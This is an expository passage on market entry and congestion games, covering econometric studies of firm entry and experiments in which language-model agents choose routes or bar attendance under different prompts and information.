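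Equilibrium is still defensible as a first approximation. A forecast halfway between equilibrium and 50 percent would have had a typical error of only 11 points. The size of that adjustment was chosen with hindsight, but its direction was predictable, since noisy choice should always pull entry toward one half. Equilibrium also put the six kinds of market in the right order, although entry varied less across them than predicted. Its predictions were more accurate when the gambles were small. In the two games with k at 4 and no gain or loss above 8 points, observed entry was 58 and 55 percent, against a prediction of 50. Large random payoffs seem to have made it harder for players to notice how crowding affected their earnings.

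Models of learning predicted behaviour better than equilibrium did. I-SAW, the best of the benchmark models supplied by the organizers, assumes that players often repeat their last choice, especially if nothing surprising has happened. When they do reconsider, they rely partly on their average experience and partly on a few remembered rounds. This differs from the reinforcement rule, in which every past payoff adds to a running score. The players showed strong inertia, repeating their previous choice 75 percent of the time but choosing the option that would have been better in the last round only 67 percent of the time.

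The winning submission modified I-SAW by limiting memory to six rounds. Such a short memory can produce a bias that all players share, because rare events are usually missing from it. If a gamble brings a large loss 7 percent of the time, six rounds will contain no such loss in about two cases out of three, and entering will look better than it is. When the rare event is a large gain, entering will look worse than it is. In one of the 40 games with k at 5, the gamble lost 70 points 7 percent of the time and otherwise won 5, and the entry rate was 57 percent. In another, it won 90 points 7 percent of the time and otherwise lost 7, and the entry rate was 24 percent. The equilibrium rate was 33 percent in both.

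## Evidence from the entry decisions of real firms

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter announces the market's capacity and then counts the entrants. Economists who study real markets, such as those for car dealers or airlines, can also count the entrants, but they usually have to infer the capacity from that count. They have therefore mostly assumed that the number of firms is an equilibrium number, which is what experimenters set out to test.

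### Why economists count firms

Suppose Anna and Ben are each considering opening a car dealership in the same small town. Before fixed costs, a lone dealer would earn 10 and two dealers would earn 4 each. Anna's fixed costs are 7 and Ben's are 6. Each would make money alone but lose money if both entered, so there are two pure equilibria, one with only Anna in the market and one with only Ben.

This is a problem for an economist who wants to estimate profits from data on many such towns. The usual method is to find the profits that make the observed outcomes most likely, but equilibrium theory doesn't give the probability that the dealer will be Anna rather than Ben. It does predict that there will be exactly one dealer. As in the laboratory game, the equilibria differ in who enters but have the same total, so the economist can use the number of dealers instead of their identities.

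Bresnahan and Reiss (1990), in *Entry in Monopoly Market*, built statistical models from equilibrium conditions of this kind and applied them to new-car dealers in isolated markets. They estimated how large a market had to be to support one dealer and how large to support two. They concluded that the first dealer did not block the second and that the second dealer's arrival did not reduce profit margins by much.

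### The population needed to support a firm

In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, Bresnahan and Reiss (1991) extended the method to larger numbers of firms. They chose 202 isolated towns, typically county seats in the western United States, at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people. They counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in each town.

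Their central concept is the entry threshold, the population at which a given number of firms just break even. Suppose a firm has fixed costs of $100,000 and earns $50 from each resident it serves. It needs 2,000 residents to break even. If a second firm arrives and prices stay the same, the town needs 4,000 residents to support both. But if competition halves the profit per resident to $25, each firm needs 4,000 residents and the town needs 8,000. The population needed *per firm* has doubled, and that increase measures how much the second firm intensified competition.

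To estimate the thresholds, Bresnahan and Reiss assume that a town has N firms when the Nth firm makes a profit and one more would not. These are the two conditions that define a pure equilibrium in the laboratory game. Profits depend on population and other local conditions, plus a random term that all firms in a town share. If the random term has a standard normal distribution and Π(N) is the profit that the model predicts for each of N firms, the probability of finding exactly N is

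Φ(Π(N)) − Φ(Π(N + 1))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The estimates are the values that make the actual counts in the 202 towns most likely.

There were 45 towns with no tire dealer, 39 with one, 39 with two, 24 with three, 13 with four and 42 with more. The first dealer needed about 500 people. The table combines that figure with the ratios from one version of the model, so the populations are approximate:

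| Tire dealers | Residents needed per dealer, relative to one dealer fewer | Population needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 500 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 1,850 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 3,550 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 4,900 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 6,300 |

A second dealer nearly doubles the number of residents each dealer needs, while a fourth or fifth hardly changes it. Bresnahan and Reiss had expected the effect of each additional dealer to decline more gradually.

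They checked this result by phoning 165 tire dealers for prices. Adjusted for quality, prices were about 8 percent lower in towns with five dealers than in towns with one, and most of the drop came with the third dealer. Prices in the San Francisco Bay Area were another 20 percent lower. The thresholds alone could not have revealed that second gap, because a ratio near 1 means only that competition has stopped changing, which would also be true of a cartel that kept its prices fixed however many firms joined.

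The estimates also depend on where the economist draws the boundaries of the market. In the most isolated towns, a second dentist raised the population needed per dentist by 82 percent. In a sample of small counties that included less isolated ones, the figure was 13 percent. An experimenter knows who the players are, but an economist studying real firms has to judge whether a dentist 15 miles away competes in the same market.

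### Airlines that differ

Bresnahan and Reiss could treat the dentists in a town as similar, but airlines differ more. In *Estimation of a Model of Entry in the Airline Industry*, Berry (1992) set out to measure one difference, the advantage an airline has when it already flies from the cities at either end of a route. He studied 1,219 routes between large American cities in 1980. Over six months, airlines that already served both cities entered a new route in 6.5 percent of the cases where they could have, while those that served neither did so in 4 of 47,600 cases. On 3.4 percent of routes, at least one airline entered while another left, which would be hard to explain if all airlines were equally suited to every route.

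Berry showed that the number of firms that enter in equilibrium can still be unique when firms differ. In his model, a firm's profit is the sum of two parts. One part is the same for every firm in the market and falls as the number of firms rises. The other is the firm's own advantage or disadvantage, which does not depend on who else enters. If the firms are ranked from most to least profitable, the equilibrium number, N*, is the largest N for which the Nth firm would make money in a market of N firms.

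- If more than N* firms entered, the least profitable of them would lose money, so it should leave.
- If fewer than N* entered, at least one of the top N* firms would be outside. It could make money by joining, so it should enter.

Every pure equilibrium therefore has N* firms. The exact probability of each total is still hard to calculate, because some routes had as many as 26 potential entrants and up to 11 actual ones. There are more than 7 million ways to choose 11 airlines from 26, and the calculation requires adding up a huge number of such cases. Berry instead had a computer draw random profits for every airline, counted how many would enter, and searched for the parameter values at which the simulated entry best matched the data.

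Berry also wanted to use the identities of the entrants, so he had to assume an order of entry. The estimated effect of competitors on profits was 0.53 when he assumed that the most profitable airlines moved first, and 4.90 when he assumed that airlines already on the route did. He preferred the second estimate, partly because that model fitted better, but he described the statistical grounds as somewhat weak. Under the theorem, the total number of entrants does not depend on the order of entry, but estimates that also use the entrants' identities can.

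### When the number is not unique

Berry's proof requires all rivals to reduce a firm's profit equally. Suppose a large airline and two small ones are considering a route. The large one would earn 5 alone, and its profit falls by 3 for each small airline that enters. A small one would earn 4 alone, but its profit falls by 1 if the other small airline enters and by 5 if the large one does. If the large airline enters, neither small one can make money, so there is an equilibrium with one firm. If both small airlines enter, each earns 3 and the large one would lose 1 by joining, so there is also an equilibrium with two firms.

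Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, allow each airline to have a different effect on its competitors and make no assumption about which equilibrium occurs. As a result, they cannot in general determine a single value for each feature of the market, only the set of values consistent with the observed pattern of entry.

There can also be more than one equilibrium number of entrants if firms benefit from one another's presence. In Seale and Olson's markets with a minimum number of entrants, the same capacity allowed either an empty market or a nearly full one.

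Finally, the proof covers only pure equilibria. Anna and Ben also have a mixed equilibrium, in which Anna enters with probability 2/3 and Ben with probability 1/2. The town then gets two dealers a third of the time and none a sixth of the time. Ignoring the mixed equilibrium is easier to justify for dealerships than for students in a laboratory, because an owner who finds the town too crowded can close and stay closed. But assuming a pure equilibrium is doubtful in a new industry, where firms commit money before they know what their rivals will do.

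### Managers who misjudge the competition

The American market for local telephone service was such an industry. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened it to competition, and many newcomers rushed into the same cities. In *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) asked whether some managers were better than others at anticipating their rivals' entry. They used the cognitive hierarchy model, which does not assume that firms are in equilibrium.

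In the article's 2010 manuscript, Goldfarb and Xiao studied 234 medium-sized cities in 1998. The average city had 2 new telephone companies, out of 25 licensed to operate in the state. In their version of the model, zero-step firms enter any city that would be profitable without competitors, rather than choosing at random. One-step firms therefore avoid cities that look attractive enough to draw many competitors. Because each firm's beliefs depend only on what lower-level firms do, the model predicts a single outcome. Goldfarb and Xiao could therefore use the firms' identities without assuming an order of entry.

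In the model, the average number of steps, τ, varies with the background of each firm's chief executive. The model assigns a higher τ to executives whose background is associated with entering cities with few competitors, after allowing for how attractive the cities are. The average τ was 2.59, which implies that 7.5 percent of firms ignored the competition and 19 percent thought one step ahead. This is well above the 0.73 estimated for the laboratory entry game, but the two figures are hard to compare because a zero-step player is defined differently in each case.

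Experience and education both mattered, but each mattered less when an executive had the other. Among executives without a degree in economics or business, those with five years in the industry had a τ about 26 percent higher than those with one year. Among the majority who had such a degree, experience made almost no difference. Newcomers with the degree had a higher τ than newcomers without it, but by these estimates the advantage disappeared after about 11 years, and the average executive had nearly 18 years of experience. Graduates of the most selective universities had a τ about 7 percent higher, although Goldfarb and Xiao had found no evidence in a 2008 draft that university quality was related to ability.

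The estimates also had some success in predicting survival, which was not part of the data used to produce them. Only 43 percent of the firms from 1998 were still operating independently in the industry in 2002, and those with a higher estimated τ were more likely to be among them. A one-step increase in τ was associated with a survival rate 35 percentage points higher, but with 96 firms this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 18 points.

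A shakeout in 2001 drove many of the entrants out of business, and the number of companies fell from 98 in 2000 to a low of 64. The survivors together still served 195 cities, compared with 190 before. Average τ rose to 4.35 in 2002, and most of the executives' characteristics no longer predicted it well. Goldfarb and Xiao interpret the increase as movement toward equilibrium. It is unclear how much of it came from firms learning and how much from the failure of firms that had chosen badly. By 2002 firms could also see where their rivals already operated, so better information may explain some of the apparent improvement in reasoning.

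The link with managers' backgrounds has other possible explanations. Experienced executives may have had inside information about their rivals' plans, or competitors may have avoided them because they were better at running a company. Goldfarb and Xiao found that firms with more experienced executives were no more likely to survive after entering a city, which counts against the second explanation. However, they acknowledge that they cannot prove their interpretation or directly test their model against Nash equilibrium.

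### How much a good fit proves

Suppose a town needs 2,500 people to support two dentists, but the second dentist always arrives when the population reaches 2,000, and a new one takes over whenever one gives up. An economist who assumes equilibrium would estimate the threshold at 2,000. The model would fit the data very well, but it would not reveal the excess entry, because it would treat a town of 2,000 as able to support two dentists. In the laboratory, the excess would be immediately visible as entry above the announced capacity. To detect it among real dentists, the economist would need separate evidence on profits or losses.

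Laboratory results also give reason to doubt the assumption that the most profitable firms enter first. In Seale and Olson's groups with entry fees, total entry was close to equilibrium, but many of the entrants were players with high fees. Anyone who saw only the totals and assumed that the players with the lowest fees had entered would have underestimated the entrants' costs.

More recent methods can relax the assumption of equilibrium. For example, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) show how to estimate games played over time when players' beliefs are not in equilibrium. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008) instead compared firms' bids in Texas electricity auctions with the Nash prediction. Goldfarb and Xiao report that older and more experienced firms bid closer to that prediction.

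Where such tests are not possible, a model's fit may not show whether firms respond to one another. Berry compared his full model with a simpler one in which airlines ignore their competitors. Routes had an average of 1.63 airlines. The full model predicted 1.70 and the simpler one 1.33, but the simpler model had a slightly smaller average squared error on individual routes. The predictions differed far more when Berry asked what would happen if every airline had access to the airports at both ends of every route. The simpler model predicted an average of 6.3 airlines per route, and the full model 2.1.

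## Experiments with language-model agents in entry and congestion games

A language-model agent plays an entry game by reading a prompt and replying with a choice. The prompt must include the history of play as well as the rules, because the model retains nothing between rounds. Usually every player is a copy of the same model. The copies may lack the variety that kept Arthur's simulated bar-goers from all doing the same thing, so the outcome depends heavily on how strongly each agent responds to the last result.

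### Forty commuters who settled down

Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, simulated 40 commuters who chose between two roads on each of 20 days. The first road takes 20 minutes plus 3 for every car on it, and the second takes 40 minutes plus 1 for every car. The only division that is a pure equilibrium puts 15 cars on the first road and 25 on the second, and both trips then take 65 minutes. A driver who switched from the first road to the second would take 66 minutes, and one who switched the other way would take 68.

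The agents relied on their memories of past travel times and could not communicate. On the first day all 40 took the first road, which is faster when empty, and needed 140 minutes. Only some of them then switched. If all of them had, they would have needed 80 minutes on the second road while the first stood empty, and would then have switched back. After six days, exactly 15 agents were on the first road and 25 on the second, and the split stayed there.

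This group reached a pure equilibrium in about a week, whereas Duffy and Hopkins's groups of six people took at least 40 rounds or never reached one. Coin tosses would not produce this result, since they would put about 20 cars on each road.

However, Liu and colleagues had written some of the necessary restraint into the prompt by telling agents to be reluctant to change their habits and to remember that other commuters were adjusting too. In a second experiment, 40 agents chose when to leave for work through a bottleneck, and Liu and colleagues tried removing each instruction. Without the reminder about other commuters, agents kept leaving earlier to avoid congestion, which moved the congestion earlier too. Without the reluctance to change, they overreacted, and the group converged more slowly or not at all. The instruction about habits was deliberately vague, which helped identical agents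 make different choices in the same situation.

People showed similar inertia without being asked to. The road experiment shows that language-model agents can reach equilibrium when the prompt makes them slow to change their choices, but not that they would do so without such a prompt. The evidence is also limited, because Liu and colleagues describe only one 20-day simulation and do not name the model.

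### The same game with different records of the past

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o play two routing games for 40 rounds each, and varied only how the prompt described earlier rounds. Amnon Rapoport and three co-authors had run the same games with groups of 18 people in a study published in 2009, so the agents' choices can be compared with human ones.

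In the first game, drivers choose between two identical routes. Each route costs 210 points plus 10 for every driver on it, and a driver earns 400 points minus the cost. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone earns 100 points.

The second game adds a free shortcut that joins the congested part of one route to the congested part of the other, so a driver who takes it avoids the fixed charge of 210. The second congested stretch costs at most 180, when all 18 drivers use it, so the shortcut is always the cheapest choice. In equilibrium everyone takes it and earns only 40. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver worse off.

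The history that the agents saw varied in three ways. It was either a full transcript of the agent's earlier exchanges or a short summary of each round. It reported either the agent's payoffs or its regrets, meaning how much more it would have earned on the best route. And it covered either everyone's choices or only the agent's own. Averages over all rounds were as follows:

| History shown | Drivers on the first of two routes (equilibrium: 9) | Drivers on the shortcut (equilibrium: 18) |
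|---|---|---|
| Transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Transcript, payoffs, own choices | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Transcript, regrets, everyone's choices | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Transcript, regrets, own choices | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Summary, payoffs, own choices | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Summary, regrets, everyone's choices | 8.8 | 17.4 |
| Summary, regrets, own choices | 7.9 | 17.7 |
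| People | 9.0 | 14.8 |

The averages for the first game are weak evidence of equilibrium play because the two routes are identical, so any group that doesn't favour one of them will average nine drivers on each. Agents who read transcripts swung from one route to the other. In a typical round, the less popular route had only about 15 percent of the drivers, or roughly 3 of the 18. With summaries it had about 40 percent, as expected if each driver chose a route by tossing a coin. The swings lowered earnings. When 15 drivers take one route and 3 take the other, the average driver earns 60 points instead of the 100 earned with an even split.

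Large swings could occur with summaries too. In one example from Goodyear and colleagues, 13 drivers took the lower route in the first round, 17 took the upper one in the second, and 14 took the lower one in the third. But the group generally moved closer to equilibrium over the 40 rounds with summaries, and showed little or no tendency to do so with transcripts.

Goodyear and colleagues read some of the agents' explanations and found that agents with transcripts often considered only the round just finished. One agent correctly predicted that drivers would leave the crowded route for the other one, then chose it too. Such reasoning would make a group overshoot, but a few explanations can't establish why the groups behaved differently.

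The second game is a better test because random choice would put only 6 drivers on the shortcut. The number who took it ranged from 4.7 to 17.7, even though the model, rules and equilibrium were the same. Showing agents their regrets helped most in this game, which makes sense because an agent that sees zero regret every time it takes the shortcut no longer has to compare the routes itself.

The agents compare less well with people than the table first suggests. According to the instructions, which Goodyear and colleagues adapted from the human experiment, players learn their own payoff and the number of drivers on each route. Agents who saw this information averaged 4.7 drivers on the shortcut with transcripts and 10.9 with summaries, both well below the 14.8 for people. Agents came closer to equilibrium than people did only in versions that showed them their regrets or hid the other drivers'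 choices. Seeing totals did not help Duffy and Hopkins's subjects either.

Drivers who stay off the shortcut may help the group by overlooking the best choice for themselves rather than by cooperating. With 4 drivers on the shortcut and 7 on each older route, the average trip costs 298 points, against 360 when all 18 take the shortcut. The explanation that Goodyear and colleagues report from the version with the fewest shortcut users was about avoiding congestion on one road, not about sparing other drivers.

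### A crowded bar with no stated payoffs

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, gave their agents no goal. They placed 20 copies of GPT-4o at random on a grid with a bar in the middle and ran the simulation ten times, for 1,000 steps each. At every step an agent could move one square or stay put, send a message to nearby agents and write itself a note. The bar became uncomfortable when it held 12 or more agents, but only those inside saw this in their prompts.

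Most of the agents headed for the bar without being told to. In all ten runs, attendance rose to the limit and then tended to settle slightly above it. The game has no payoffs, so it has no Nash equilibrium to compare this with. The closest benchmark is 11, the largest comfortable crowd, which attendance consistently exceeded.

The agents behaved differently from one another, although they all began with the same prompt and no memories. Some never entered the bar. When the bar first became crowded, agents that had been inside longer were more likely to stay. In one run, an agent repeatedly left to make room for others.

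The word "bar" also affected the agents' behavior. When Takata and colleagues replaced it with "library", agents went in individually instead of gathering in groups first. Equilibrium theory cannot account for this effect because it uses only the payoffs. Takata and colleagues attribute it to associations that the model learned from its training text, which any forecast of these agents would have to consider.

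### Three or four agents and an overloaded system

In Mori and Johnson's (2026) *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, agents decided whether to draw on a shared resource, such as electricity or computing power, that could serve only C of them at a time. An agent won a point if it drew on the resource when at most C agents did, or stayed away when more than C drew on it. Otherwise it lost a point. The prompt included the group size, the capacity, attendance in the last 5 to 10 rounds, and an instruction to win as often as possible.

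The study had 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents. In groups of four with a capacity of 2, larger models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 percent. Mori and Johnson compare both figures with 31.25 percent, the expected rate if each agent went independently with probability C/N, here one half. They conclude that the agents perform worse than coin tosses and that more capable models make the system less safe.

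The benchmark makes sense for an operator because it sets average demand equal to capacity, but self-interested players would not follow it. If the other three agents each decide by coin toss, an agent wins half the time by going and only one time in eight by staying away. An agent trying to win as often as possible should therefore go more often than the benchmark rate.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the safest probability of going may differ from the one that gives the best payoffs. For three agents and a capacity of 1, they calculate that the number of winners is highest when each agent goes half the time, which overloads the system in 50 percent of rounds. They do not calculate the symmetric equilibrium, but it follows from their payoff rule.

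An agent wins by going if at most C − 1 others go, and by staying away if at least C + 1 others go. If exactly C others go, it loses either way. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent goes with the probability p that makes going and staying away equally likely to win.

- With N = 3 and C = 1, going wins if neither of the others goes, and staying away wins if both do. Hence (1 − p)² = p², so p = 1/2. Two or three agents then go in 50 percent of rounds.
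- With N = 4 and C = 2, going wins if at most one of the other three goes, and staying away wins if all three do. Hence (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³, so p is about 0.653. The chance that three or four agents go is 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴, or about 57 percent.

Mori and Johnson also used a third setting, with N = 3 and C = 2. A player who stays away can never win in this setting, because the system is overloaded only if all three go. The only symmetric equilibrium is for all three to go every time, so the payoff rule itself encourages constant overload.

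| Setting | Overload if each goes with probability C/N | Overload in the symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| N = 3, C = 1 | 25.9% | 50% |
| N = 3, C = 2 | 29.6% | 100% |
| N = 4, C = 2 | 31.25% | 57% |

By this standard, the smaller models' 53.8 percent is about what equilibrium predicts. The larger models' 72.5 percent is still high, but it is consistent with some equilibria. In one set of equilibria, two of the four agents always go, one always stays away, and the fourth may go with any probability because it loses either way. The overload rate can therefore be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Average attendance would be a better test than overload, since it lies between 2 and 3 in all of these equilibria.

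The comparison between larger and smaller models has other weaknesses. The 43 runs also differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in whether the experimenters reversed 15 percent of decisions at random. Mori and Johnson warn that these differences may have affected the result, and they give no margins of error for the two overload rates.

Another of their findings is also hard to reconcile with the 72.5 percent. At least three of the four agents must have gone in each overloaded round, so the average agent should have been part of an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. But when Mori and Johnson sorted all their agents by behaviour, they put 19 of the 20 agents from the larger-model runs with groups of four into a category whose members were part of an overload in only 21 percent of rounds on average.

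The 154 agents fell into three "tribes", whose members went 85, 59 and 20 percent of the time. But the agents came from separate runs, so most members of a tribe never played together. Many of the differences also reflect the prompts. Agents told that they were cautious usually ended up in the tribe that went least often, and agents told that they were optimistic usually ended up in the one that went most often. Duffy and Hopkins, by contrast, observed gradual sorting among people who had all received the same instructions.

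### A prompt that recommends the bar

In Ilami and Heydari (2026), *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, the prompt pushed agents towards entering. Ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, played an El Farol game for 20 rounds. Agents who went to the bar earned 10 points each if fewer than seven went and lost 2 each otherwise, while those who stayed home earned 1. The prompt called the bar "usually the better choice" and said agents should stay home only if they expected too many others to go. Ilami and Heydari chose this wording because it prevented a collapse in which the agents herded at home.

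Attendance in this experiment is therefore poor evidence on whether language models find equilibrium by themselves. The recommendation does not change the equilibrium, but the researchers expected it to affect the agents' behaviour and chose the wording accordingly.

Ilami and Heydari mainly tested whether agents do better when they can see what particular others have done. All agents learned the total attendance after each round. The researchers varied the number of links that let one agent see another's past choices, from none to 90, at which point everyone could observe everyone. They ran 12 simulations at each level. The group's total earnings, with later rounds weighted slightly less, averaged 192 with no links and 125 with all 90.

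In a pure equilibrium exactly six agents go, which is also the best outcome for the group, and the group would earn 821 on this scale. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium each agent goes about 71 percent of the time and the group earns 128, the same as if everybody stayed home. Agents without links did somewhat better than independent players at the mixed equilibrium, and full information removed that advantage. Agents in both conditions fell far short of the pure equilibrium.

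Seeing who had entered did, by contrast, help Duffy and Hopkins's subjects. But these simulations stopped after 20 rounds, about half as many as even the fastest human group needed. The arrangement of the links also affected earnings. With 40 links, groups earned 163 when a few agents were much better connected than the rest and 110 when the links formed two clusters joined by a bridge.

### Whether agents respond enough to crowding

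In most of these experiments, agents became less willing to enter after a crowded round, as negative feedback requires, but the strength of the response varied greatly.

Takata and colleagues found that agents inside the bar stayed put in 76.5 percent of steps when it was uncrowded and 42.4 percent when it was crowded. Agents outside stayed put in 39.0 percent of steps when the bar was uncrowded and 81.2 percent when it was crowded. The second comparison is less convincing, because the bar was uncrowded early on, when agents were still walking towards it. The grid also helped prevent swings. Agents could move only one square at a time, so they could not all leave at once, unlike drivers, who can all switch roads overnight.

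Ilami and Heydari measured how agents responded to past attendance in the runs where each agent could observe only some of the others. When an additional tenth of the agents it observed had gone to the bar, an agent's chance of going next time fell by about 1 percentage point. An additional tenth of the agents it did not observe lowered that chance by 4.6 points, probably because everyone learned the total. This feedback worked in the right direction, but a seventh visitor turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 2 for the other six, so agents that are merely less inclined to go after a crowded evening will often go in the wrong numbers.

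Some of Mori and Johnson's agents hardly responded at all. In groups of three with a capacity of 1, they gave all three agents the same personality and used only the larger models. Equilibrium overload in this setting is 50 percent, but the results ranged from 25 to 89 percent:

| Personality in the prompt | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
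| Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Optimistic, expects room at the bar | 89% |

The optimists had a strong reason to go less often. Even if each went only 80 percent of the time, an agent would win 4 percent of rounds by going and 64 percent by staying away. The prompt included recent attendance and the agent's own results, along with an instruction to expect that the bar would not be too crowded. Despite the feedback, the agents kept going to the bar. A forecaster would have needed to read the prompt, not just know the payoffs, to guess the direction of this error.

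Mori and Johnson attribute such failures mainly to correlation, because similar agents see the same history, reason alike and move together. Their measure gives this explanation little support in these groups. It equals 3 when three agents' choices are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. The four groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, while a control group of coin-tossers scored 2.80. Mori and Johnson note that a high score does not mean the agents behaved differently in any useful sense, since three agents who nearly always go can score high if the few times they stay away are unrelated. The optimists overloaded the system because each went too often, whereas Goodyear and colleagues' drivers with transcripts got the average right but moved together.

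## Experiments on identical agents that receive the same message

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) showed that changing only the daily traffic message in one game can produce both kinds of shared failure, in which agents move together or all share the same bias.

The game has two identical roads. A road that carries n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, or close to 100 minutes if nearly everyone uses it. With 50 commuters, 25 use each road in the only pure equilibrium. Each trip then takes 60 minutes, and a commuter who switched roads would take 61.6.

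Each commuter was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode turned off. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's own roads and travel times over the past five days, and the day's message. It also told the agent to think about how other drivers might react to the same information. The first day's roads were random, and the agents chose for the remaining 59. Ezaki and colleagues ran ten such groups with each of four messages:

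- no report;
- yesterday's travel time on each road;
- a tip naming the road that had been less crowded;
- the same tip plus a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so the road might become congested.

From day 6 onward, the results were as follows:

| Message | Average travel time (minutes) | Agents who changed roads each day | Agents who took the road that was emptier the day before |
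|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Numbers | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| Tip plus warning | 95 | 7% | 4% |

Fifty commuters who tossed coins would average 60.8 minutes, so no message did as well as chance.

Without a report, the agents overreacted to the last result, like the learners described earlier who all respond to the last result in the same way. In one group, 29 drivers were on the slower road on the second day. All 29 then switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 on one road and 2 on the other. After that, nearly the whole group changed roads every day. Each road averaged about 25 drivers, as equilibrium predicts, but on any given day one was jammed and the other almost empty.

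With the warning, about 48 of the 50 agents took the same road day after day. This is far from an equilibrium. When 47 drivers are on one road and 3 are on the other, each of the 47 takes 95.2 minutes, but any one of them could switch, become the fourth driver on the other road and take 26.4 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten groups to day 100, and none left this pattern.

The warning that agents would rush to the empty road kept them from doing so. Nearly all of them expected the others to switch and stayed on the crowded road, so the empty road stayed empty, and the next day's message repeated the recommendation and the warning. An agent that thought one step further would have realized that the others had read the warning too and would stay where they were, and it would have taken the empty road. In the cognitive hierarchy model, deeper thinkers choose the options that shallower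 thinkers underuse, but these agents behaved as though they had all stopped reasoning at the same step.

The agents' one-sentence explanations fit this account. In one group, 89 percent of the explanations mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, and half mentioned both this and the agent's own slow trips. Ezaki and colleagues caution that such explanations don't establish how the model reached its choice. But the agents were not learning from their travel times. In groups of 20 that received the warning, agents changed roads after 3 percent of their slow trips. The few that had a fast trip on the empty road always went back to the crowded one the next day.

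### Separating a shared bias from variation

Ezaki and colleagues split the cost of congestion into two parts. If a share p of the drivers is on one road, the average trip takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

Let f be the share of drivers who take the road that was emptier the day before. It equals either p or 1 − p, so it is just as far from one half as p is. The average of (f − ½)² over many days is the squared distance of the mean from one half, plus the variance. Leaving out days that follow an exact tie,

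average travel time = 60 + 160[(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f]

The first term is the cost of a shared bias, which arises when agents take yesterday's emptier road too often or too rarely on average. The second is the cost of day-to-day variation in how many take it. Averages over the ten groups were:

| Message | Minutes lost to shared bias | Minutes lost to variation |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 34.1 | 0.1 |
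| Numbers | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Tip | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Tip plus warning | 34.1 | 0.2 |

Agents with no report and agents with the warning lost the same amount of time because of opposite biases. Agents with no report nearly always took the road that had been emptier the day before, so traffic swung between the roads, while agents with the warning almost never took it, so traffic stayed where it was. The variation term is small in both cases because the agents' response hardly changed from day to day, even when traffic swung widely.

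The travel times imply that the correlation between choices, ρ, was about 0.85 with no report, if each road averaged half the drivers over time. With the warning, ρ was close to zero, even though the agents were nearly identical. Like Mori and Johnson's optimists, they looked independent by this measure only because they almost always made the same choice.

Similar agents become visibly correlated when their information changes. On day 31 of five new runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with the previous day's travel times. Between 86 and 98 percent of the agents changed roads that day, and the jam moved to the other road. Travel times later fell to around 70 minutes. In five other runs, they replaced the travel times with the warning, and no agent took the emptier road that day. A forecaster who had estimated ρ during the 30 days of warnings would have had no indication that almost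 all the agents were about to change roads.

### Different messages for different agents

Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In groups of 20, the rest received yesterday's travel times:

| Agents warned | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

About 70 percent of agents who see the numbers take yesterday's emptier road, compared with 4 percent of those who see the warning. If both groups keep behaving this way, warning 30 percent of the agents brings the overall share to about half. This resembles the way rational players offset naive ones, but here no one needs to be rational as long as the two groups have opposite biases.

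The calculation explains the average better than the variation. It predicts a travel time of about 60 minutes when 5 of the 20 players are warned, but the real groups took 65 minutes because the number of players on each road still fluctuated.

Giving every agent more information did not reliably help. When Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's travel times to the tip, the average trip rose from 64 to 80 minutes because too many agents took the recommended road. When they added the times to the warning, the average trip fell only from 95 to 86 minutes, although every agent could see that the other road had been much faster. The wording also mattered. A stronger warning put nearly every agent on one road, while one of two paraphrases of the original warning reduced the average to 83 minutes.

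### Other models and reasoning settings

The warning had the same general effect on other models, but the cost varied widely. Each average comes from five groups of 50:

| Model | Tip (minutes) | Tip plus warning (minutes) | Share on yesterday's emptier road, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 21% |
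| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 7% |

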